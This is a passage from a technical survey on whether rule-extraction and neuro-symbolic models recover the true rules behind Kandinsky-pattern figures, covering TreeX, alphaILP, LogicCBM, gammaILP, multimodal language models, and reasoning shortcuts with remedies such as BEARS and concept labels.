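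The rules predicted the same class as the network on 89.0% of the test graphs, averaged over three runs. Because the network made no errors, the rules must have misclassified about 11 of the 100 test graphs. Lu and colleagues quote 82.7% for LogicXGNN, 79.8% for GraphTrail and 31.1% for GLGExplainer. They took these results from an earlier paper, so the methods may not have explained the same trained network.

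Lu and colleagues argue that TreeX recovers the "exactly two" logic, but some of the rules they present are too broad. Under their interpretation of the concepts, two of the rules that favour the positive class simplify to "a house, and a wheel or a grid" and "a house and a wheel". Both are also true of a graph with all three shapes, which is negative, so other rules have to outweigh them for that graph to be classified correctly. The condition "but not all three" may therefore be expressed only through the relative weights of the rules, where a reader can't easily find it. Lu and colleagues criticise LogicXGNN for the opposite error, a rule that accepts a graph with too few shapes, only a house.

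TreeX does better with rules about absence. In a second data set, BA-Neg, one of the four classes consists of graphs with neither a house nor a five-node ring. TreeX learned a rule for this class that requires three concepts to be absent. The rule accepted every training graph in the class, and 99.6% of the training graphs it accepted were in the class. When Lu and colleagues prevented TreeX from using "not", the average overlap between its class probabilities and the network's fell from 92.3% to 71.6%.

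Removing individual rules also showed that the most important ones supported the predicted class. But removing a rule changes only the scores that TreeX reconstructs, not the original network, so this doesn't show that the network uses the rules.

TreeX would need changes to work on the symmetry figures. If edges join every pair of objects, each node's immediate surroundings already include the whole figure, so the sub-graphs TreeX collects could not isolate a pair of partners. TreeX's rules also have no variables. They can state that a concept is present, but unlike a single Prolog clause, they can't require two objects to have the same height, whatever that height is.

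## Do models that reason with explicit rules find the right one?

The methods described so far explain networks that are already trained. Neuro-symbolic models instead use explicit rules to reach their answers. A neural network recognises the objects in an image, and a logical component applies the rules to them. Whether such a model finds the label rule depends mostly on how much of it the researchers supply. A model given the whole rule applied it almost without error, and models given suitable predicates can recover short rules. A recent model that has to invent its own predicates recovered two simple rules but only half of the two-pairs rule.

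### Applying a rule that researchers supply

In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) gave their model the correct rule for each of six Kandinsky patterns. The model only had to apply each rule to images, which it does in three steps.

Shindo and colleagues' method starts with YOLO, a widely used object detector, which they trained on 15,000 random figures that followed no pattern. For each object it detects, YOLO returns a position, a probability for each colour and each shape, and a probability that an object is there at all.

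The model then turns these numbers into facts with probabilities. If the detector assigns a 90% probability to object a being red, the fact colour(a,red) gets a probability of 0.9. Relations need an extra function. The one for "close together" calculates a probability from the distance between two objects' centres, and Shindo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 separate examples. Training on labelled objects ties the output "red" to red objects. Without those labels, colours and shapes can swap meanings, as *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes for a similar task.

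The last step is inference. For every way of assigning objects to the rule's variables, the model multiplies the probabilities of the conditions. Three conditions with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.73. Since one successful assignment is enough, the model combines the results x₁, …, xₙ with a smooth version of "or":

γ log ( exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ) )

If γ is small, this is close to the largest result. For results of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and a γ of 0.1, it is 0.90. The model scales the values down if any exceed 1. Every operation is differentiable, meaning the output changes smoothly with the input, so the gradient methods that train neural networks could also adjust each rule's weight. However, the rules stayed fixed in these experiments.

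One of the six patterns requires five objects on a line, two of which agree in shape and colour. With the names changed to match the earlier examples, its program is:

```
positive(F) :- contains(F,A), contains(F,B), contains(F,C),
               contains(F,D), contains(F,E), on_line(A,B,C,D,E),
               same_shape(A,B), same_colour(A,B).
same_shape(X,Y)  :- shape(X,S), shape(Y,S).
same_colour(X,Y) :- colour(X,K), colour(Y,K).
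```

The program has no condition like different(A,B), which the earlier Prolog example needed. The model classified all the test figures correctly, so it must have some other way of assigning different objects to different variables. Anyone who copied the program into another system would have to add the condition.

Shindo and colleagues compared the model with two neural baselines, ResNet-50 and a small neural network applied to the output of the same object detector. The table shows accuracy on test figures, half of which were positive.

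| Pattern | Model given the rule | Detector and small network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 100.0% | 98.07% | 50.81% |
| Three pairs, one matching and two mixed | 100.0% | 91.27% | 51.65% |
| Two objects close together | 100.0% | 91.40% | 54.53% |
| Red triangle close to an object of another colour and shape | 95.60% | 78.37% | 57.19% |
| Five objects on a line, two alike | 100.0% | 66.19% | 51.86% |
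| Nine circles, three of each colour | 95.20% | 50.76% | 50.76% |

These results don't show that the neuro-symbolic model is better at finding rules, because only the baselines had to find them, using 5,000 training figures, or 1,000 for the nine circles. Both baselines reached 100% on the training figures of every pattern, so ResNet-50 had evidently memorised its examples. On two pairs, the small network did well once it received a list of objects. If the negatives came evenly from all combinations, a network that had learned the broad hypothesis would score 93.9%, so the small network had probably learned something about colour too.

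For the model with the supplied rule, the stated rule is the same as the label rule, so the model's accuracy equals its fidelity, the share of figures on which the stated rule matches its answers. On the nine circles, that share is only 95.2%. Errors in detection or in the soft inference must cause the mismatches. A rule about nine objects is sensitive to small uncertainties. If the model assigns each object's colour a probability of 0.98, the product of the nine probabilities is only 0.83.

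For the nine circles, Shindo and colleagues made the problem easier by leaving out the original challenge's near misses. The rule "three circles of each colour" may be the simple hypothesis that those near misses refute, so their result doesn't solve the original challenge.

They also tested the model on CLEVR-Hans, where large cubes are grey during training but have other colours in the test. On the three-class version, the model scored 98.40% on the test images, compared with 70.34% for a convolutional network. The researchers had supplied rules that don't mention grey, so this false clue could not affect which properties the model checked. They acknowledge that this protection requires somebody to know the rules already.

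### Searching with supplied predicates

alphaILP, a later system from the same group, learns its rules from labelled images. It uses the same three steps to test a rule on a figure, and adds a search. The search starts from a very general clause, such as "the figure contains an object", and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, the system scores every candidate on the labelled images and keeps the best few, a procedure known as beam search. Training then gives each surviving clause a weight.

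In its developers' tests, alphaILP classified Kandinsky figures more accurately than neural baselines, and its accuracy did not fall when they used only a tenth of the training data. Because alphaILP writes out the rule it learns, a researcher can also compare that rule directly with the label rule.

The supplied predicates can contain much of the answer. In their 2021 experiments, Shindo and colleagues provided predicates for "same shape", "same colour", "different shape" and "different colour". With these, the whole two-pairs rule fits in one clause, if the four variables stand for different objects:

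```
positive(F) :- contains(F,A), contains(F,B), contains(F,C), contains(F,D),
               same_shape(A,B), same_colour(A,B),
               same_shape(C,D), different_colour(C,D).
```

With only fixed values, such as colour(A,red), the system would need a separate clause for each of the 54 positive combinations counted earlier.

A search with variables takes a lot of computation, however. In a figure with four objects, there are 24 ways to assign different objects to the four variables of the clause above. With nine objects, there are 3,024. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* identifies scoring every candidate as the main computational burden in alphaILP's search. The paper's own system, NEUMANN, uses gradients to estimate which clauses are promising instead of testing each one exactly. It also needs less memory, because its memory use grows with the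 sum of the number of facts and the number of clauses after objects have replaced the variables, while memory use in earlier systems grows with the product. For 1,000 facts and 10,000 such clauses, the sum is 11,000 and the product is 10 million. The paper reports that NEUMANN outperformed neural baselines on Kandinsky patterns.

### Comparing learned logic with known logic

In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) compared the formulas their model learned with those that generated the data. They built on the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then uses them, usually in a weighted sum, to predict the class. A weighted sum can't represent "exactly one of these two concepts" (XOR, written ⊕).

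Vemuri and colleagues put a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the class. Each gate receives two concepts and can become any of 16 functions, including "and", "or" and XOR. To make training possible, they replace each function with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. For concepts with values a and b, XOR becomes

a + b − 2ab

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, XOR gives 0.74. During training, each gate learns a weight for each of the 16 functions, and its output is the largest weighted result. The stated rule is the function with the most weight, so it describes the gate exactly only when the other weights are negligible. Suppose a gate has a weight of 0.6 for XOR and 0.4 for "or". If both concepts are present, the weighted results are 0 for XOR and 0.4 for "or", so the gate outputs 0.4, although the stated rule implies 0.

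The researchers tested the model on three artificial data sets. The first two, XOR and 2XOR, apply XOR to two and three inputs, respectively. The third, CLEVR-Logic, contains rendered scenes. Its concepts are kinds of object, such as spheres and cones, and a logical formula defines each class. One class, for example, contains scenes with a sphere or a cone but not both.

| Known formula | LogicCBM's formula | LogicCBM's error | Error of DCR, an earlier model |
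|---|---|---|---|
| c1 ⊕ c2 | The same | 0% | 0.4% |
| not (c1 ⊕ c2), and c3 | The same | 0% | 0.5% |
| not (c1 ⊕ c2), and not c3 | The same | 0% | 1.7% |

The table shows the results for CLEVR-Logic from two training runs. They are evidence of rule recovery because readers can check that the two formulas agree on all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no concepts. LogicCBM also returned the correct formulas on XOR and 2XOR, with 16 and 48 trained parameters. DCR, which can use only "and", "or" and "not", returned "c1 and not c2, or c2 and not c1" for XOR. This formula is longer but equivalent, so both models recovered the XOR rule.

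The tests were favourable to LogicCBM because XOR was on the list of functions it could choose from, and the researchers trained its concepts with correct labels. When Vemuri and colleagues removed eight of the 16 functions, including XOR, accuracy on a set of bird photographs fell from 81.13% to 63.32%. With the full list, one of the learned formulas for the grasshopper sparrow is "mainly grey or olive-bellied, but not both". Nobody has an exact definition of the bird's appearance to check this formula against.

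LogicCBM's formulas, like TreeX's rules, have no variables, so a researcher applying the model to the two-pairs pattern would have to supply concepts for pairs.

### Inventing predicates from known ones

The supplied vocabulary may lack a predicate that the rule needs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues present NeSy-π, a system that builds new predicates from the ones experts supply. For example, it can define "blue sphere" as an object that is blue and a sphere, then use this as a single condition in longer rules. The tests use a three-dimensional version of Kandinsky patterns.

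NeSy-π can also define relations between groups of objects. In one example, the task is to recognise objects arranged as a check mark. A separate module first groups objects that lie on the same line, and NeSy-π then defines a predicate for two lines with particular slopes. This lets a rule use a Gestalt concept, but the researchers had to decide beforehand to look for lines.

To choose between candidate clauses, the system calculates the average probability that each clause assigns to the positive examples. A score of 1 means that every positive example satisfies the clause. On the two-pairs pattern, the broad hypothesis would also score 1, so the system needs a second score, based on the negative examples, to reject it.

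The new predicates have meaningless names like "inv_pred3", but each is defined in terms of known predicates, so a reader can work out what it means.

### Inventing predicates from images

gammaILP, the system in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, starts without any named colours, shapes or relations. It receives images and their labels, and works as follows.

1. It cuts out every area that isn't grey, the colour of the background, and treats each as an object.
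2. A network already trained on other images turns each object into a list of numbers, and the system sorts similar objects into clusters. With ten clusters, each might hold roughly one kind of object, such as red triangles.
3. For each figure, the system records which clusters and which pairs of clusters occur in it. A small network learns to predict the label from these records. Its weights can be read as rules such as "positive if p(V,R)", where V and R are clusters and p is a predicate without a name.
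4. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, looks at objects from the two clusters and describes the relation between them. The system then merges similar descriptions into one general rule.

The tests used three patterns, with 30 training figures and 30 test figures for each. In "one-red", a figure is positive if it has at least one red object, and in "one-triangle" if it has at least one triangle. The third is "two pairs". The paper reports the highest accuracy from ten runs.

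| Model | One-red | One-triangle | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gammaILP with a vision transformer | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| gammaILP with a different image encoder | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Vision transformer alone | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| ResNet | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For one-red, gammaILP learned one rule for red squares and another for red circles and triangles. Together these cover every red object, so they are equivalent to the label rule, "contains a red object". Its rule for one-triangle is also correct. However, two older rule-learning programs, RIPPER and C4.5, reached 100% on both patterns when they received clusters from the same kind of encoder. The hard part of these two tasks therefore seems to be forming good clusters, since simple methods can find the rule from them.

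The two-pairs scores are weak evidence that the system learned anything. If someone guessed the labels of 30 figures in each of ten attempts, their best attempt would have at least 19 correct answers (63%) about two times out of three. The system's best score, 75%, can't come from 30 test figures because that would require 22.5 correct answers. It could come from 15 correct answers out of 20, and the paper uses 20 test figures in a separate set of experiments. Guessing would reach that score in about one of every five sets of ten attempts.

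### Half of the two-pairs rule

For the two-pairs pattern, gammaILP's final rule is that a figure is positive if it contains two objects with the same shape and different colours. This describes the mixed pair but leaves out the matching pair. The paper acknowledges that the rule accepts every positive figure but also some negatives.

Under the same assumptions as the earlier two-pairs table, 324 of the 495 combinations of four objects contain two objects with the same shape and different colours, so the rule accepts them. Only 54 of these are positive, which means the rule wrongly accepts 270 of the 441 negative combinations. It is much broader than the broad hypothesis, which wrongly accepts 54 negatives.

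The merged rule is also broader than what the system had learned. It came from two learned rules, one about triangles and the other about circles. Neither covers squares, so a figure with two red circles, a blue square and a yellow square would satisfy the merged rule but not the two learned rules. The paper reports the accuracy of the system and the precision of the merged rule, but not how often the system and the merged rule agree. The paper's one rule without false positives covers only some of the positive figures, as the narrow hypothesis does.

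The way gammaILP represents a figure probably explains the failure. The unnamed predicate p(V,R) is true when the figure contains an object from cluster V and an object from cluster R. The calculation doesn't compare the objects' shapes or colours. The language model described the two clusters as "same shape and different colours", but for yellow and red triangles, "one is yellow and the other is red" would be just as accurate.

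Such a record also doesn't show how many objects of each kind a figure contains. A figure with two red circles, a blue square and a yellow square is positive. A figure with one red circle, two blue squares and a yellow square is negative, because three squares and one circle can't form two pairs. If each cluster holds one kind of object, both figures contain objects from the same three clusters, so no rule about which clusters occur can separate them. More training figures would not solve this. The system would have to count objects or compare them directly.

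### Rules from general-purpose models

The same paper tested general-purpose models that accept images on the figures, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported how well the models classified test figures and what rules they produced.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the correct rules for one-red and one-triangle, but o3 got both wrong. For one-red, it gave the rule that all four shapes have the same size. None of the three models stated the correct rule for two pairs.

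The next table shows how well each stated rule for two pairs would classify figures if applied without error. The middle columns are calculations, again assuming four objects per figure and equal numbers of positives and negatives. The last column gives the measured accuracy of each system's own classifications.

| System | Stated rule for two pairs | All 441 negatives | All 54 near misses | Own classifications |
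|---|---|---|---|---|
| gammaILP | Two objects have the same shape and different colours | 69.4% | 75.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | The number of triangles is even | 75.9% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The number of objects of each shape is even, and there are at least two colours | 90.8% | 58.3% | 46% |
| o3 | All shapes have the same colour | 44.9% | 41.7% | 50% |

Every positive figure satisfies GPT-5's rule, because four objects that form two pairs of equal shape must include zero, two or four triangles. The paper nevertheless says that the rule has low recall, meaning that it misses many positives. On ordinary negatives, the rule would be more accurate than gammaILP's. It is still wrong, since it ignores colour and treats triangles differently from circles and squares. If the negatives came evenly from all combinations, it would wrongly accept about seven of the 15 negative training figures,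 so checking it against the examples should have been enough to reject it.

Gemini's rule is close to the broad hypothesis. The paper says the rule has very low precision, but on a balanced test, any rule that accepts every positive figure has a precision of at least 50%, even if it also accepts every negative. With ordinary negatives, the precision would be about 84%. The paper therefore judges these rules too harshly, at least for figures with four objects.

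### Does a stated rule predict the model's own answers?

For one-red, GPT-5 stated a rule equivalent to the label rule but classified only 38% of the test figures correctly. The fidelity of its explanation to its own classifications was therefore also 38%, so a reader who used the explanation to predict GPT-5's answers would have done worse than by tossing a coin. For one-triangle, the fidelity was 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified every figure correctly in both tasks, so its stated rules had a fidelity of 100%.

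On two pairs, Gemini's classifications didn't follow its stated rule either. If the test negatives were ordinary ones, the rule would have been right on about 91% of figures, while Gemini was right on 46%, so its classifications must have differed from the rule's on at least 45% of figures. If all the negatives were near misses, they must have differed on at least 12%.

The 38% may not be exact, since eleven correct answers out of 30 would be 37% and twelve would be 40%. It may be an average or come from another set of figures. GPT-5 may also have stated the rule in one conversation and classified the figures in another. A general-purpose model's explanation still needs its own test, because the model produces the stated rule as text and nothing forces it to apply that rule to the next image. The model that Shindo and colleagues built, by contrast, has to calculate its answer from the rule.

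GPT-5's errors on one-red can't come from failing to find the rule, so they must come from misrecognising the objects or misapplying the rule to them. Another experiment in the paper suggests that GPT-5 could combine recognition with reasoning in a different setting. The models received images of handwritten digits and facts about how the digits were related, with random strings in place of the relations' names. GPT-5 learned complete rules in all six tasks. gammaILP's rules were incomplete in two tasks, one requiring a rule with at least four variables and the other at least six.

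All of these models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A researcher could run the same test on any newer model by asking it for the rule, having it classify new figures in the same conversation, and measuring how often its classifications match the rule it gave. The researcher could then repeat the test with a written list of each figure's objects in place of the image. If the model followed its rule on the lists but not on the images, the disagreement would come from failing to recognize the objects in the images.

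## Can the stated rule be right while its concepts mean something else?

A neuro-symbolic model can apply the correct rule and label every figure correctly while describing red squares as blue triangles. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model reaches correct labels through concepts that don't have their intended meaning. The risk arises when researchers train the model on final labels alone, because nothing then ties the output called "red" to red objects. Shindo and colleagues avoided the problem by training their object detector on labelled objects. Such labels are easy to produce for artificial shapes but take much more work for photographs, so most neuro-symbolic models have to learn their concepts from the final labels.

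### Three figures with something in common

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* uses a Kandinsky task that resembles an intelligence test question. Each example consists of three figures with three objects each, and every object is a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or yellow. A figure's repetition type for colour is whether its objects' colours are all the same, all different, or two the same and one different. Its repetition type for shape is defined the same way. An example is positive if all three figures have the same repetition type for colour, or if all three have the same type for shape.

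For instance, suppose the first figure has two red objects and a blue one, the second has two yellow objects and a red one, and the third has two blue objects and a yellow one. The example is positive whatever the shapes are. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes this task, called Kand-Logic, in a collection of tests called rsbench.

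The researchers give the model this rule, so its neural network only has to assign a colour and a shape to each object. During training, the only feedback is whether the model's label was right. One label carries little information about nine objects. There are 9⁹, or about 387 million, ways to assign one of nine kinds to each object, and about 202 million of them make the example positive. Training on thousands of examples narrows the possibilities, because the network has to treat similar objects alike, but it can't narrow them down to one.

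### Seventy-two ways to be right

The following count is a worked illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose a network can tell all nine kinds of object apart but may attach the wrong names to them. The rule depends on whether colours repeat, not on which colours they are, so the network can permute the three colour names in six ways without changing any label. It can do the same with the three shape names. The rule also treats colour and shape alike, so the network can name colours as shapes and shapes as colours. That makes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways to name the objects, only one of which is intended.

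If every combination of objects can occur, and the network always gives the same kind of object the same name, no other relabelling leaves every figure's label unchanged. Merging two kinds, for example, changes some labels. A network that classifies both red and blue objects as "red" detects two objects of the same colour in a figure with three different colours, so it accepts some negative examples.

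The next table describes a single figure under two of the wrong relabellings. The first replaces red with blue, blue with yellow, and yellow with red. The second swaps red with square, blue with circle, and yellow with triangle.

| | Correct names | Colour names rotated | Colours and shapes exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | red triangle | blue triangle | yellow square |
| Object 2 | red square | blue square | red square |
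| Object 3 | blue circle | yellow circle | blue circle |
| Colours | two equal | two equal | all different |
| Shapes | all different | all different | two equal |

Suppose this figure is part of an example that is positive because each of its three figures has two objects of the same colour. With correct names, the explanation for this figure is that two objects are red. If the colour names are rotated, the explanation becomes that two objects are blue, which is the wrong colour, but it is still right that two objects share a colour. If the colour and shape names are exchanged, the explanation becomes that two objects are squares, although the figure contains only one square.

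The usual comparisons would not reveal any of this. The model's accuracy is 100%, and the stated rule is the label rule. Applying the stated rule to the true colours and shapes gives the model's output on every example, so fidelity is 100% too. The error shows only when somebody checks the names of individual objects or uses the concepts for another purpose, such as finding figures with a red object. In a more serious example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a driving model can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still act correctly, as long as both mean "stop". The same confusion would be dangerous in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency.

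*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* shows a shortcut that a model learned on the Kandinsky task. The model classified every red object as a square, every blue object as a circle and every yellow object as a triangle, yet it labelled every example correctly. If it had also classified the colours correctly, it would have ignored the true shapes and missed examples in which only the shapes follow a common pattern. It had probably swapped shape and colour, as in the last column of the table.

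### The formal condition

Let g stand for the true concepts in an example, α(g) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network has a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

but α(g) differs from g for at least one g. This version of the condition assumes that each image has only one correct description and that each description has only one correct label. Both hold for Kandinsky figures. A shortcut is not a failure of training, because the model has reached the best possible score on the labels.

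Before training a model, researchers can count the mappings α that satisfy the condition. If there is more than one, labels alone can't identify the intended concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues built a tool for this, countrss, which translates the condition into a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions.

They demonstrate this on rules with three yes-or-no inputs. When the training data contain all eight combinations, there are 6 solutions for "and" and 24 for XOR, which is true if an odd number of inputs are true. The 6 solutions for "and" are the possible orders of the three inputs, so they appear to include the intended one. XOR also gives the same result if the network negates any two inputs, which multiplies the count by four.

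Leaving combinations out of the training data makes the ambiguity much worse. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. For "and", it rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative, because "and" is false for seven of the eight combinations.

### Measuring concepts as well as labels

Concept accuracy is the share of colours and shapes that the model names correctly. Measuring it requires the true properties of the test objects, which a Kandinsky generator supplies. Bortolotti and colleagues also measure concept collapse, which shows whether the model uses fewer concepts than it should:

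collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of concept combinations that occur in the true or predicted descriptions, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. A model that sorts nine kinds of object into three has a collapse of 1 − 3/9 = 0.67.

The values below are calculated for idealised models, with all nine kinds equally common and half of the examples positive.

| What the model does | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Collapse |
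|---|---|---|---|
| Names everything correctly | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Switches "blue" and "yellow" | 100% | 67% | 0 |
| Rotates the three colour names | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Exchanges colours and shapes | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| Names colours correctly and infers each shape from the colour | 80% | 67% | 0.67 |

Collapse is 0 for every relabelling because the model still uses all nine descriptions. The measure therefore shows when a model has merged concepts, but not when it has misnamed them.

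Another measure, calibration, compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A model that is 95% confident about every colour but right only a third of the time has a calibration error of 0.62. If it gave each colour a probability of one third, its calibration error would be 0. It would be no better at recognising colours, but a user would know not to trust it.

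Researchers trained DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that calculates exact probabilities from a logical rule, on the sums of certain pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. It got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. The calibration error was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, so the model's confidence in its sums was well founded but did not indicate that it was misreading the digits.

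### An ensemble that expresses doubt

The BEARS method doesn't try to prevent shortcuts. It aims to make a model less confident about the concepts they affect. It trains several concept-recognising networks one after another and averages their predictions. Each new network is trained to maximise

label score + γ₁ × difference from the average so far + γ₂ × the network's own uncertainty

The first term rewards correct labels. The second measures how much the new network's concept probabilities differ from the ensemble's average, which includes the new network. The third rewards spreading probability over several concepts. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms.

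If two networks get the labels right but disagree about which objects are red, their averaged prediction for red is uncertain. The average stays confident for concepts they agree on because the labels allow only one reading. On the Kandinsky task, an ensemble that gave equal weight to all 72 relabellings would give a red square a one-ninth probability of being each kind of object, and the labels don't support any more specific conclusion. The researchers found that ensembles of five to ten networks were enough to improve calibration greatly.

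On the digit task, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 0.69 to 0.37. The ensemble's confidence in the digits it predicted was therefore closer to its actual accuracy, which stayed at 43%.

The Kandinsky experiment tested whether this uncertainty can show which objects a person should label. It used 4,000 training examples and an ensemble of five. The researchers cut out each object and passed it to the network separately, because the model struggled with whole figures. They also had to label ten red squares at the start, because the model couldn't reach a decent label accuracy without any concept labels. The model then labelled examples very accurately, but through a shortcut. Of the 72 relabellings, 8 give a red square its correct label, including the one in the last column of the single-figure table.

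The researchers then repeatedly requested labels for the ten objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, concept accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than with random selection. Label accuracy was high in all three cases.

The choice of objects may not explain the whole difference. If the nine kinds are equally common, 50 random objects include all nine more than 97% of the time, and labels for all nine rule out every wrong relabelling. Random selection therefore probably provided enough information to identify the concepts, yet it stayed at 75%. A network that already gets the labels right may be slow to change its concepts, and an ensemble of five may learn better from the same labels. The researchers also weighted concept labels differently, at 25 for DeepProbLog and 10 for DeepProbLog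 with BEARS. Training the plain model on the objects that BEARS selected would show how much the selection contributes.

### Five models on Kand-Logic

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five models on Kand-Logic. Two were neuro-symbolic models that receive the rule, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The other three were a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary neural network, and a model that uses CLIP, a network already trained on images and text. The concept bottleneck model received 20 examples with concept labels, covering only red, squares and circles. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the classes and over ten training runs.

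| Model | Labels (F1) | Concepts (F1) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A good label score doesn't guarantee good concepts. DeepProbLog had the correct rule and a label score of 0.87, but its concept score was no better than guessing among three colours and three shapes. If the collapse score counts kinds of object, 0.69 means that the model used about three of the nine on average. A model that inferred each object's shape from its colour would also use three. Logic Tensor Networks used all the concepts but named most of them wrongly, which is consistent with the model having swapped their names.

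The concept bottleneck model predicted concepts best and labels worst. Its label score of 0.36 is barely above the 0.33 that a model would get by always giving the same answer, if half of the examples are positive. Bortolotti and colleagues blame the model's final layer, which can only add up weighted concepts and can't express a rule about repetition.

The concept scores for the ordinary network and CLIP are less reliable. Neither model outputs colours or shapes, so the researchers estimated the scores with concept activation vectors, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept. They warn that this can underestimate what a network has learned, so CLIP's score of 0.32 doesn't show that it can't tell red from blue. The paper is also inconsistent about collapse. The main text suggests that the method makes collapse look lower, but the appendix suggests that the method makes it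 look higher.

### What each remedy achieves

Remedies can be compared by how many of the 72 relabellings each one leaves possible. These counts are again calculations, and they assume that the network satisfies each new requirement perfectly.

| Added to the training | Relabellings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 |
| Labels for red squares | 8 |
| Labels for red squares and blue circles | 2 |
| Labels for red squares, blue circles and red circles | 1 |
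| The task "does the figure contain a red object?" | 12 |
| That task and "does it contain a triangle?" | 4 |
| Both tasks and "does it contain a blue square?" | 1 |
| Redrawing the image from the concepts | 72 |

Labelling concepts is the only remedy that Bortolotti and colleagues consider reliable in general. For Kand-Logic, the labels must cover at least three kinds of object, and three are enough in principle if they are well chosen. In practice the network needs more labels, because it also has to learn what the labelled objects look like.

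Training on several tasks at once works when a wrong name that is harmless under one rule causes errors under another. Adding another rule about repetition would leave all 72 relabellings in place, while adding "does the figure contain a red object?" would remove 60 of them. This approach doesn't need labels for individual objects, but somebody has to find suitable tasks and label the examples for them.

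Processing objects separately with one shared network prevents the model from using different names for the same colour or shape in different places. If each of the three figures had its own network, each could permute the colours and the shapes independently, and at least 6³ × 6³ × 2 = 93,312 relabellings would leave every label unchanged. Sharing one network still leaves 72, and it doesn't compensate for missing training examples. In the digit task MNIST-EvenOdd, a model learns sums only from pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that this leaves 49 possible shortcuts even if the model processes each digit separately.

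Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the image from the reported concepts. This discourages the model from collapsing different concepts into one, because if red triangles and red squares share a name, the second network can't tell which to draw. But the second network can learn to draw a red object whenever it receives the word "blue", so reconstruction doesn't rule out any one-to-one relabelling of the concepts.

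### One labelled picture of each kind

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, used very few concept labels but chose them to cover every concept. They gave their model, Soft-PNet, one labelled picture of each of the nine kinds of object in Kand-Logic, along with three slightly distorted copies of each picture.

A network turns every picture into a list of numbers. The average of the lists for one kind is its prototype, and a new object probably belongs to the kind whose prototype is nearest. If d_c is the distance from the object to the prototype of kind c, then

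probability of kind c = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²)

where the sum covers all nine kinds. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.5 and 2 and the others are much larger, the probabilities are about 82% and 18%.

The model then combines these probabilities with the rule. Before training, the researchers store a large sample of descriptions that fit the rule. For each training example, the model selects the 20 descriptions that the prototypes make most probable among those that agree with the example's label. It trains the network towards their average, with more weight on the more probable ones. It also keeps trying small changes to the descriptions, such as a different colour for one object. It discards changes that would break the rule, accepts any other change that makes the description more probable, and occasionally accepts one that makes it less probable. This is the "soft" part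 of the method, which avoids settling on one description too early.

Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with the method from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which also uses prototypes but needs a separate training formula for each task. Both models learned from 3,000 examples. The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
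|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with a task-specific formula | 91.5% ± 2.3 | 83.8% ± 3.7 | 89.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 90.3% ± 2.2 | 81.6% ± 7.4 | 76.5 |

Soft-PNet was slightly less accurate, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. It trains about 15% faster and doesn't need a new formula for each task. Both models named concepts more accurately than they labelled examples, the reverse of what happens with a shortcut. Labels for all nine kinds rule out all but the intended names, so the remaining errors are probably ordinary recognition errors. An example contains 18 colours and shapes. If errors were independent, a model with 91.5% concept accuracy would get all 18 right only about a fifth of the time, so many of the errors evidently don't affect the label.

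The comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributes. A network trained only on the nine labelled pictures might already recognise most of these simple shapes, and the researchers did not report such a baseline for Kand-Logic. Their evidence that the labelled pictures matter comes from other tasks. In one, models judge whether a four-by-four Sudoku made of handwritten digits is valid. A valid board stays valid under any of the 24 possible relabellings of the four digits. An earlier soft-grounding method without prototypes judged 76% of boards correctly but recognised only 32% of the digits, where guessing would give 25%. Soft-PNet judged 90% of boards correctly and recognised 99% of the digits.

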